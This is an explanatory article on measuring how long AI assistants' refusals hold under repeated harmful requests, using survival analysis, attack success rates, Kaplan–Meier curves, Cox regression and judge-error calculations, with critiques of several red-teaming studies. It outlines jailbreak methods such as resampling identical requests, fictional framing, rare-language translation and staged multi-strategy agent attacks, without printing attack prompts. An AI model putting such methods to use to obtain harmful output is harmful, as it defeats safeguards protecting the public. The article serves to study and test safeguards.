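# Measuring how long an AI assistant's safeguards last under repeated attempts

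## Refusals, repeated attempts and the time to first failure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs, built on large language models, that answer messages written in ordinary language. Their developers want them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or defrauding a pensioner. Anything that stops the assistant from giving such help is a safeguard. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and some add separate filters. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes classifiers for biology and cybersecurity that ship with the model and can decline a message. If a message obtains the harmful help anyway, the safeguard has failed, which people in the field call a jailbreak.

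Safety tests often report a refusal rate. Testers send each of a few hundred harmful messages once and count the refusals. That rate is roughly the right measure for a person who asks once, but for a person who keeps asking, it is more useful to know how long the safeguard lasts. Testers can measure this with survival analysis, the statistical study of waiting times until an event, such as a patient's relapse or the fracture of a metal part. Here the event is the assistant's first harmful answer, and testers can count the wait in attempts instead of years.

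### Why the same message can get two different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw one token at random. Each token drawn affects the scores that follow, so early draws strongly influence the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, unlike one that opens with "Sure".

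Temperature is a constant that divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i / τ) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / τ) over all tokens j, where τ is the temperature. Suppose only two opening tokens are possible, and the refusing one scores 7 points higher than the complying one. At temperature 1, the complying token has a probability of about 0.09%. At temperature 0.5 that drops below one in a million, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 3%. A real answer involves hundreds of draws, so no single token determines whether it is harmful, but a very improbable harmful answer can still appear if someone repeats the request enough times.

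Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, repeating each request unchanged 10,000 times per model at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests when it answered once, choosing the most probable token at each step, and on 74.0% at least once in the 10,000 answers. For the more recent Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

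The same prompt can produce different responses even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the servers, which process many users' messages together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one ranks higher.

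In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often the outcome changes when the same request is repeated. He ran 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a judge labelled each answer a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. On average, the label changed between runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Across all temperatures, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, so many of the changes were between refusing and partly answering. Larsen notes that larger commercial models may be more consistent.

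Developers who build on a commercial model cannot always turn down its randomness. Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Pozo Ramos in *temperature*, a reference entry for programmers.

### Attempts, requests, judges and success rates

A request is the harmful thing an attacker asks for, however they word it. An attempt is one message sent to obtain it and the assistant's answer to that message. Someone who asks for the same thing in ten ways has made ten attempts at one request.

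A judge decides which answers count as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as a function that takes a request and its answer and returns 1 if the attacker succeeded and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of stock refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can affect the result more than the safeguard does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, 100 times each. When they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, all 50 requests produced at least one failure. The share was 50% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and about 42% when people informally read the answers. Some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

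The usual summary is the attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that papers mostly use it for the share of *requests* obtained, not the share of attacks that succeed, and that the number of attempts per request varies from paper to paper. Writing ASR@N for the share obtained at least once within N attempts makes that number explicit. Leaving N out causes mistakes. In a 2023 comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize, one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first had drawn 392 answers per request and the second only one. A method that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap between 89% and 31% is no evidence that the first method was better.

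### The first failure as a waiting time

Let T be the number of the first attempt that succeeds. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) proposes T itself as a safety measure, and *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) uses the same definition. The survival function S(N) is the probability that T is greater than N, meaning that the safeguard has not failed after N attempts.

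Take the simplest case, in which every attempt has the same probability p of failure and no attempt influences another. The safeguard lasts through N attempts only if it refuses N times in a row. Each refusal has probability 1 − p, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so

S(N) = (1 − p)^N.

The first failure comes at attempt t if the assistant refuses t − 1 times and then fails, which has probability (1 − p)^(t − 1) × p. This is the geometric distribution.

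The attacker makes attempt N + 1 only if none of the first N succeeded, which has probability S(N) = (1 − p)^N. Adding these probabilities from N = 0 gives the mean number of attempts, 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p. The median is the N at which (1 − p)^N equals one half, which is ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p)). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is close to p, so the median is about 0.69/p. Similarly, the chance that the safeguard has failed reaches 95% when (1 − p)^N equals one twentieth, after about 3.0/p attempts.

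| Refusal rate per attempt | p | 5% chance of failure by attempt (about) | Median (about) | Mean | 95% chance of failure by attempt (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 5 | 69 | 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 51 | 693 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 513 | 6,931 | 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 99.9999% | one in a million | 51,300 | 693,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 million |

Refusal rates of 99% and 99.99% look alike on a chart, but the average lifetimes of the safeguards differ by a factor of a hundred. The number of attempts needed to break a safeguard also varies widely at any given rate. If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, one attacker in twenty gets through by about the fifth attempt, while another one in twenty, equally skilled, is still trying after 299. The mean of 1/p attempts is a poor guide to either case, and the probability that the safeguard has failed by then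 is about 63%.

Constant p has another consequence that people find hard to accept, which is that the process has no memory. After a thousand refusals the next attempt is exactly as likely to succeed as the very first one was. (This holds when p is known. For a tester who doesn't know p, a thousand refusals are good evidence that it is small, but they change the tester's estimate and leave the safeguard as it was.)

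The assumptions are close to true when an attacker sends the same message to the same model, in a fresh conversation each time. Davidov and colleagues list ways these assumptions can fail: a chat service may let earlier answers influence a regenerated one, and an attacker may rewrite the message after each refusal. T still has a clear meaning in those cases, but the formula (1 − p)^N no longer describes it.

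The table also shows how accurate a judge has to be. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge who wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, with independent errors, will count about 39.5% of requests as obtained after 50 attempts even if no attempt succeeded. These errors also shorten measured lifetimes. If the true p is 0.01%, the same judge would give a measured failure rate of about 1.01% per attempt and a median lifetime of about 69 attempts instead of 6,931. Almost all the failures recorded in such a test would be false alarms. To measure a rare failure by counting, testers need a judge whose false alarms are even rarer, or a person to check each failure the judge reports.

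### Hazard, cumulative hazard and censoring

The hazard h(t) is the probability of failure at attempt t, given no failure before it:

h(t) = [S(t − 1) − S(t)] / S(t − 1).

With constant p the hazard is simply p at every attempt. A rising hazard would mean that the safeguard wears out under repeated attempts. With a falling hazard, a safeguard that gets through the early attempts becomes less likely to fail at each later one. (When testers compute one hazard over many requests, it can also fall for a duller reason, namely that the easy requests fail early and leave the hard ones behind.)

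The cumulative hazard H(t) is the sum of the hazards from attempt 1 to attempt t. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. If the hazard is a constant p, H(t) equals p × t, which is the expected number of failures in t attempts if the attacker kept going after the first one. The probability of surviving all t attempts is S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)), which is close to exp(−H(t)) as long as each hazard is small.

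Real tests eventually stop, usually because the money runs out, and some requests will not have failed by then. Statisticians call such a request censored. We know only that its T is larger than the number of attempts made. Here is an invented test of five requests with a limit of ten attempts each.

| Request | Attempts made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Failure at attempt 2 |
| B | 3 | Failure at attempt 3 |
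| C | 7 | Failure at attempt 7 |
| D | 10 | No failure, censored at 10 |
| E | 10 | No failure, censored at 10 |

Working through it attempt by attempt:

| Attempt t | Requests without a failure before t | Failures at t | h(t) | H(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 to 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
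| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 8 to 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

A tester who sent each request once would have reported a refusal rate of 100%. ASR@10 is 60%. (The hazards at attempts 2, 3 and 7 climb from 0.20 to 0.33, but each is a single failure over a shrinking count, and nobody should read a trend into them.)

Leaving out D and E gives an average lifetime of (2 + 3 + 7) / 3 = 4 attempts. Treating D and E as failures at attempt 10 gives 6.4. Both figures are too low, because D and E lasted longer than ten attempts by an unknown amount. If all five requests shared one p, the right estimate of p would be the 3 failures divided by all 32 attempts, or about 9.4%, and the mean lifetime would be about 10.7 attempts.

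Some published medians cover only the cases in which the safeguards failed. Topol gives a median time to failure of 2 attempts for Llama 3.2 3B, but in the same test 54 of the 60 requests had not failed after ten attempts. The median over all 60 must therefore lie beyond attempt 10, so the median of 2 can only describe the six that failed. Larsen also reports a median of 2 expected attempts to first compliance, and states that this covers only the 454 pairs of request and model, out of about 3,500, in which the model complied. He had 20 answers per pair, so he could hardly have measured a lifetime much longer than 20 attempts.

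Davidov and colleagues require that, for a given request, the number of attempts allowed does not depend on when the failure would come. In practice, this means setting the limit before seeing any answers. A tester who abandons requests that seem unlikely to produce a failure and continues with the others will overestimate the hazard.

### One attacker, a set of requests, or everyone at once

"How long until it fails?" can mean at least three things, and the same safeguard gives wildly different answers to them.

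Suppose p is one in a million for every harmful message. An attacker who wants one request answered and sends 100 messages a day has an even chance of success after about 693,000 attempts, which takes 19 years. If all users together send a million such messages a day, the chance that at least one of them has obtained harmful help passes one half in under 17 hours. Angell and colleagues use the same daily volume and failure rate to argue that rare failures matter at the scale of deployment. The expected number of failures is one a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is 63%, since some days will have more than one and others none.

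Messages differ in how likely they are to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of at least one failure among n messages, each answered once, as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that message i produces a failure. A few messages with a high p can account for most of the total probability. If 999,999 messages each have a p of one in a billion and a single message has a p of 10%, the total is about 10.1%, nearly all of it from that one message.

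Benchmarks mostly report ASR@N instead, the share of requests in a set for which the safeguards have failed by attempt N. When p varies between requests, the expected ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests, and putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong answer. If half the requests have a p of 2% and the other half a p of zero, the average p is 1%, for which the table above gives a 95% chance of failure by attempt 299. The true ASR@299 is about 50%, and further attempts will not raise it noticeably.

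Chouldechova and colleagues saw this gap between averages and shares in an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models. The average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many requests had become less likely to succeed on a single attempt, while the chance for others had risen from practically zero to slightly above it, which made at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

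Which of these measures a developer should use depends on the harm. For phishing emails, it is sensible to measure how long the safeguards last against one determined attacker, because each attacker needs their own email. Where a single leaked answer could do catastrophic damage, as Jones and colleagues stress, the developer should measure the time until the first failure against any attacker.

### Attempts, turns, hours and dollars

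T counts attempts, which is convenient because every log contains them, but a tester could also count conversations. If each conversation has ten turns, the attacker makes ten attempts in each, so a tester who counts conversations will report a lifetime a tenth as long as one who counts messages. Topol cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues that measures survival in conversation turns, though the event in that work is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one.

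The number of hours a safeguard lasts depends on who is attacking. At p = 0.1%, the median number of attempts to first failure is 693. An expert who writes ten messages an hour needs 69 hours to make that many, while a script that sends 10,000 an hour needs about four minutes. The expert's messages presumably have a higher p than the script's, since otherwise there would be little reason to hire an expert. Some automated attacks compute for hours before they send a single attempt. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues warn that equal numbers of answers do not mean equal effort, and they mention token use and elapsed time as ways to measure effort.

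A lifetime measured in attempts can be converted to dollars as well as hours. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so an attempt with 200 tokens in and 800 out costs about 1.7 cents. For a hypothetical assistant with those prices and a p of 0.01%, the median lifetime of 6,931 attempts comes to about $116. Batch processing halves the price, which halves the lifetime in dollars but leaves the number of attempts unchanged. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a message before any output, whether the sender pays depends on the category of the refusal, but the message always counts against the sender's rate limit.

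The unit used to measure time to first failure can reverse a comparison. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding against assistant X and costs 2 cents, while each attempt against assistant Y has a 0.05% chance and costs half a cent. Y lasts twice as long in attempts, with a median of about 1,386 to first failure against 693 for X, but only half as long in dollars, at about $7 against $14.

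## Estimating a survival curve from attack logs

An attack log lists every attempt a tester made, with the request, the model, the answer and the judge's verdict. Before estimating a survival curve from the log, the tester decides what counts as one unit of time, what ends a lifetime, and how to treat requests whose lifetimes haven't ended when testing stops. These decisions are harder than calculating the curve, which is mostly counting.

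### What goes into the log

Topol counts messages, which makes sense because each one repeats the request word for word in a new conversation. Messages are a poor unit when each one builds on the last. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, count strategies instead. A strategy is a written plan for getting the assistant to fulfil the request in stages, and an attacking model carries it out in a conversation of up to ten messages. If the safeguard first fails on the third strategy, the attacker may have sent as many as thirty messages, so a lifetime of three in this test is not comparable with a lifetime of three in Topol's.

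The event must be defined with the same care. Topol's judge sorts answers into five levels: incoherent text, refusal, general background, the building blocks of the harmful help, and the harmful help itself. The last two count as failures. Counting only the last would give longer lifetimes from the same answers. Talokar and colleagues study agents, assistants that act through software tools, and count a failure only when the agent has completed every stage of the plan.

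For each request, the log then reduces to two numbers. Let C be the largest number of attempts the tester allows. The first number is the smaller of T and C, which is the attempt at which testing stopped. The second, usually written δ, is 1 if testing stopped because of a failure and 0 if it reached the limit. With a limit of ten, a failure on the tenth attempt gives (10, 1), and no failure in ten attempts gives (10, 0). A tester who keeps only the first number cannot tell these two cases apart afterwards.

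Limits can also differ between requests unintentionally, because money runs out or the provider closes the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, left out commercial models partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Suspensions that happen at random don't bias the estimate. But if they tend to happen when an attacker is close to succeeding, the tester loses the requests on which the safeguard was about to fail, and the remaining requests make it look stronger than it is.

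### The Kaplan–Meier curve

Let n_t be the number of requests still under test just before attempt t, and d_t the number that fail at attempt t. The estimated hazard is

h(t) = d_t / n_t,

and the estimated survival function multiplies the chances of getting through each attempt so far:

S(t) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t).

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. A censored request counts towards n_t until its testing stops and never counts towards d_t.

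Suppose a tester has 100 requests and allows five attempts on half of them and ten on the other half. In each half, 10 requests fail within the first five attempts. The remaining 40 in the second half are tested further, and 8 of those fail by attempt 10. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies 0.80, the share of requests that survived the first five attempts, by 32/40, the share of those still being tested that survived the next five, and so estimates that 64% of requests survive ten attempts. Dividing all 28 failures by 100 requests would put survival at 72%, which is too high because it counts 40 requests as surviving ten attempts when their testing stopped after five.

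If every request has the same attempt limit, the product equals the share of requests that have not failed by attempt t, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is 1 − ASR@t plotted for each t. The curve is still worth plotting because a single ASR@10 doesn't show whether the failures came at attempt 1 or attempt 9, but the Kaplan–Meier method only improves on this simpler calculation when limits differ.

Greenwood's formula gives the uncertainty of the curve:

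Var S(t) ≈ S(t)² × the sum, over attempts u up to t, of d_u / (n_u × (n_u − d_u)).

When few requests have failed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the survival estimate S can extend above 1. Talokar and colleagues avoid this by computing the interval for log(−log S) and converting it back.

A curve that stays above one half has no median within the test, but it still has a restricted mean, which is the average number of attempts until a failure or a fixed limit L, whichever comes first. This equals S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L − 1), the area under the curve. For the invented test of requests A to E, it is 6.4 attempts with L = 10. This is exactly the average capped at ten attempts, though it underestimates the full average lifetime. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports restricted means for agents that had up to 20 steps. Talokar and colleagues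 use the area above the curve, adding up 1 − S(s) over the strategies, so a higher number means earlier failures. This measure distinguishes two models with the same ASR@10 when one failed mostly at the start.

### Three small models and ten identical attempts

Topol took 60 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with 20 each from misinformation, illegal activities and a mixed category called general harm. Three small models were tested on a laptop: Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 3B, both from 2024, and the newer Qwen3 4B. Topol sent each request unchanged, in a new conversation every time, until the judge flagged a failure or ten attempts had been made.

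| Model | Failures by attempt 5 | Failures by attempt 10 | S(5) | S(10) | 95% interval for S(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.97 |

(The counts follow from the published shares, and the intervals from the counts by Greenwood's formula.)

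Most of Phi-3 Mini's failures came early. The average hazard h over attempts 1 to 5 satisfies (1 − h)^5 = S(5), and over attempts 6 to 10 it satisfies (1 − h)^5 = S(10)/S(5). The published figures give hazards of about 10.6% and 3.4% per attempt, and the unrounded counts give 10.7% and 3.1%. So a request that had survived five attempts was about a third as likely to fail on the next one as a request at the start. With 26 failures in the first five attempts and 5 in the next five, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

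Topol interprets the high early hazard as a "vulnerability window", a period in which the safeguard weakens, and suggests monitoring more closely or resetting the conversation during it. But the safeguard could not have weakened or recovered between attempts, because the model's weights did not change and every attempt began in a fresh conversation, so the model received exactly the same input at attempt 6 as at attempt 1. Resetting the conversation can't help, since the test already did that after every attempt.

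The set of requests still under test did change. Phi-3 Mini complied with 15 of the 20 misinformation requests within five attempts, so only 5 of the 34 requests left at attempt 6 came from that category. As the easy requests drop out, the pooled hazard falls even though the safeguard has not changed.

Phi-3 Mini is the worst of the three models for brief use, but the mistake leads Topol to suggest that a model like it, with a high ASR and a rapidly falling hazard, may suit brief, monitored interactions. When the hazard starts high and then falls, the early attempts are the most dangerous. After five attempts, the judge had seen a failure on 43% of the requests with Phi-3 Mini and on 3% with Qwen3.

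The published median times for Qwen3 and Phi-3 Mini, like the one for Llama 3.2, seem to cover only the requests that failed. Qwen3's published median is 6, although its survival curve never comes near one half. Phi-3 Mini's published median is 2, but its median over all requests falls between attempts 6 and 10, inclusive, because S(5) is 0.57 and S(10) is 0.48. If only failures are counted, a safeguard that failed on just one request out of 60, at the first attempt, would have a median of 1.

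### Using every attempt in the log

Because Topol stopped at the first failure, the log cannot directly show whether p stayed the same for a single request. To check that, a tester has to continue after a failure and compare early and late attempts at the same request. A log that includes these later attempts also gives a better estimate of ASR@N.

Suppose a tester makes M attempts at a request and k of them succeed. Pick N of the M attempts at random. The chance that all N are refusals is C(M − k, N) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The estimated probability of at least one success in N attempts is therefore

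1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

and the average of this over all requests estimates ASR@N. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for N = 5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A tester who had made only five attempts would have had to record a plain 0 or 1. Putting k/M = 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. The subset formula is right on average when attempts are independent with the same p, because every set of N attempts then has the same probability, (1 − p)^N, of containing only refusals.

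M must be at least as large as N, because 100 different attempts can't be chosen from 50. With M = 50 and N = 100, both C(50 − k, 100) and C(50, 100) are zero, so the fraction is undefined. A zero in the numerator alone is harmless. For example, 7 successes in 10 attempts leave only three refusals, so any choice of five attempts contains a success and the estimate is correctly 1. When N = M, only one choice exists, so the estimate for each request can only be 0 or 1. Estimating for N larger than M requires an assumption about how p varies between requests, which the formula does not contain.

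Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use this estimator with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. They first ran the model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. One of their attacks sends the same text at every attempt, so its 100 answers to each request were nearly identical, and the resulting estimate did not describe an attacker with 100 chances. They raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the whole experiment.

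They check for this fault by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. After the repair, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio is a warning sign but doesn't prove the fault is present, because a working filter that blocks every attempt with the same stock message also produces identical answers.

The stored attempts also give an expected time to first success. If the k successes fall in random order among the M attempts, the first comes on average at attempt (M + 1)/(k + 1), which is 50.5 for one success in a hundred attempts. Zhang and colleagues report the median of this value over requests with at least one success. Excluding the other requests does little harm when an attack succeeds on nearly every request, but when it succeeds on 15% of them, the median describes only that 15%, much like Topol's.

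A large M does not make up for a small set of requests. If the set contains 60 requests, ten thousand attempts at each will give very precise estimates for those 60 but little information about any others. Zhang and colleagues therefore build their main intervals by resampling both the requests and the attempts.

### Comparing two curves with the log-rank test

Testers often compare models or attacks at a single N, and the ranking can depend on which N they pick. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023. One wraps the request in a fictional story, and the other rewrites it repeatedly. With one answer per request for the story and up to 25 for the rewriting, the success rates were 32% and 64%. When both attacks could draw at most five answers, the rates were 66% and 16%. (The second comparison is not perfectly clean, because the rewriting attack also lost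 four of its five starting points.)

The log-rank test compares whole curves. At each attempt t it asks how many failures model A would have had if both models had the same hazard. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of requests still under test for the two models, n their sum, and d the number of failures in both together. Then A's expected number of failures at that attempt, and the variance around it, are

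E_A = d × n_A / n,

V = d × (n_A / n) × (n_B / n) × (n − d) / (n − 1).

If both models still have 60 requests under test and 12 failures occur, the expected number is 6 each. The test adds up the observed failures O_A, the expected failures and the variances over all attempts, and computes

(sum of O_A − sum of E_A)² / (sum of V).

If the hazards really are equal, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty.

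In Topol's test, the statistic is 24.9 for Phi-3 Mini against Llama 3.2 and 31.2 for Phi-3 Mini against Qwen3, so Phi-3 Mini clearly did worse. For Llama 3.2 against Qwen3 it is 0.49. With only six failures against four, that comparison could detect only a large difference, so the two models may still differ by a factor of two.

Topol also ran the test separately within each category, and four of these nine additional comparisons fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. (Here p is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the hazards were equal, not the failure probability.) Three of the four are far below the threshold. The fourth, Llama 3.2 against Qwen3 on general harm, has a p-value of 0.037 and depends on four failures for one model and none for the other. That is well above the threshold of about 0.0056 that a cautious reader would use for nine comparisons.

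The standard test also treats the two groups as unrelated, although both models received the same 60 requests. Some requests are hard for every model and others are easy for all of them. Stratified Cox regression removes that variation by comparing the models within each request.

### Adding covariates with Cox regression

A log-rank test gives a verdict on whether two curves differ. Cox regression, which David Cox introduced in 1972, estimates by how much, and it can handle several influences at once. The model is

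h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where x is a covariate such as the language of the attack (1 for French, 0 for English) and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which may take any shape. The hazard ratio exp(β) is the factor by which the covariate multiplies the hazard. When p is small and constant, a hazard ratio of 2 means half the average lifetime.

Cox found a way to estimate β without estimating h₀. Each time a request fails, the method uses the probability that it would be the one to fail, out of all the requests still under test at that moment. For request i, this probability is exp(βx_i) divided by the sum of exp(βx_j) over all requests j still under test. The baseline h₀ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The estimate of β is the value that maximizes the product of these probabilities over all failures.

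Talokar and colleagues use the method to test whether agents fail sooner in some languages than in others. They start with 176 prompts, made up of 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes up to ten strategies for each prompt in English, and the attacking model carries out the same plans in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. They stop testing a prompt after the first success or the tenth strategy. They tested three agents, built on models from 2025, in all seven languages and two others only in English. On English prompts that did not name the tools to use, the share of prompts that succeeded within ten strategies ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-Next.

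Since some tasks are much easier to obtain than others, the model gives each one its own baseline:

h_i(s | x) = h₀ᵢ(s) × exp(βx),

where i is the harmful task and s the number of the strategy. Comparisons then take place only within a task. If a task first succeeds at strategy 2 in English and at strategy 6 in Telugu, that pair contributes the fraction 1/(1 + r), where r is the hazard ratio for Telugu. A task that never succeeds in either language contributes nothing. The separate baselines also help with strategies of uneven quality, because a strong plan in third place raises the baseline at s = 3 for every language alike, provided the plans keep the same order.

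The 95% intervals for the hazard ratios, with English as 1, are as follows.

| Language of the attack | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.73 to 1.38 | 0.84 to 1.29 |
| French | 0.95 to 1.44 | 0.84 to 1.53 | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73 to 1.16 | 0.83 to 1.65 | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.95 | 0.94 to 1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80 to 1.35 | 0.79 to 1.47 | 1.18 to 2.08 |
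| Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | 0.87 to 1.69 | 0.72 to 1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas about one would by chance if language made no difference. The intervals for Hindi (up to 0.98) and French (from 1.04) only just exclude it. The clearest case is Telugu with Qwen3-Next. Such intervals are normally symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate should be near 0.57, which means a hazard a bit over 40% lower than in English at each strategy. Earlier studies found that chatbots had weaker safeguards in languages with little training data, but Talokar and colleagues find no such pattern for agents.

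The conversation records suggest that Qwen3-Next's lower hazard in Telugu comes mainly from clumsy tool use, so it doesn't show that the model refuses more often in that language. The agent made the harmful tool calls, but the results did not accomplish the stage of the plan. Hazard ratios depend on how the tester defines failure, and here only a completed plan counted, so an agent that tried to help and bungled it was recorded as a safeguard that held.

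Cox regression assumes that the covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every t. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, tested this on 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models, where the event was a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. The assumption failed for their main covariates, which measure how far the user's messages drift in meaning. They had more success with accelerated failure time models, in which a covariate stretches or shrinks the lifetime itself:

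log T = μ + σε,

where μ depends on the covariates, ε is random noise and σ sets its size. The error of the predicted survival probabilities, on a scale where lower is better, was about 0.18 for these models and 0.34 for Cox regression.

There is also a plainer difficulty. Cox designed the method for continuous time, in which two failures almost never coincide, and in a test with ten attempts they coincide constantly. Software copes by approximation. For counts of attempts it is more natural to model the discrete hazard directly, as *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* does for a different event, the step at which an agent ends its task by making a claim:

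log( h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t)) ) = α_t + βx_i.

This model is an ordinary logistic regression. The tester makes one row for each attempt at each request, up to and including the first failure, marks the row 1 if the safeguard failed on that attempt and 0 otherwise, and includes a separate constant α_t for each attempt number. Ties need no special handling, and censored requests contribute only rows marked 0. The exponentiated coefficient exp(β) is then an odds ratio, which is close to the hazard ratio as long as the hazards are small.

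### How judge errors pile up

All these methods take the judge's verdicts as correct. The calculation for a judge who wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers works for any false-alarm rate e, as long as the errors are independent. A safeguard that never fails will still appear to have failed within N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − e)^N.

| False-alarm rate e | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
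|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A judge with e = 0.01% is right about 9,999 in 10,000 harmless answers, but it would still report a failure for 63% of perfectly safe requests after 10,000 attempts at each. To keep that share under 5%, the judge could raise only one false alarm in about 195,000 harmless answers.

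Missed failures do less damage. If the judge catches a share r of the real failures, the measured hazard is

r × p + e × (1 − p).

Missing 15% of the failures makes the average lifetime look about 18% longer, whatever p is. False alarms put a floor under the hazard instead, so no safeguard, however good, can show an average lifetime longer than 1/e attempts. (Misses become serious when they are systematic. If a judge never recognises a certain kind of harmful answer, the requests that produce it will look as if they never fail.)

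This matters even within ten attempts. With e = 1%, about 10% of safe requests would appear to fail by then, and Topol reports 10% for Llama 3.2. Topol's judge agreed with human labels on 76.5% of 749 test answers, disagreed on 17.1% and placed the rest in an intermediate level, general background. Those figures do not separate false alarms from misses. There is no evidence that Llama 3.2's six failures were false alarms, but a person could have checked them in a few minutes.

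Nguyen and colleagues put each request to Llama 2-7B repeatedly. With one answer per request, none of their three automatic judges counted any failures. With 100 answers, a check for refusal phrases found at least one failure on 100% of the requests, a trained classifier on 80% and a scoring model on 50%, compared with about 42% when the answers were checked by hand. Repetition therefore exposed real failures that a single answer had hidden, but judge error accounted for more than half of the apparent increase with the refusal-phrase check and nearly half with the classifier.

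Ranking the judges from lenient to strict can't correct this, because the order changes with the type of attack. In the same study, attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language succeeded in 96% of cases when judged by refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by the scoring model. When the researchers read the final answers from Vicuna, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The classifier was more lenient than the scoring model on these attacks, with a success rate of 62.7%. It was much stricter on the fictional stories, where its success rate was zero and the scoring model's was 37.3%.

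*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports the most detailed audit of this kind. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, adding fresh random noise to the model's input each time. Two automatic judges scored all four million answers. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 as unclear. Weighted to represent the full set, the labels confirmed 14% of Granite's flags, 79% of HarmBench's, and 88% of the answers that both flagged.

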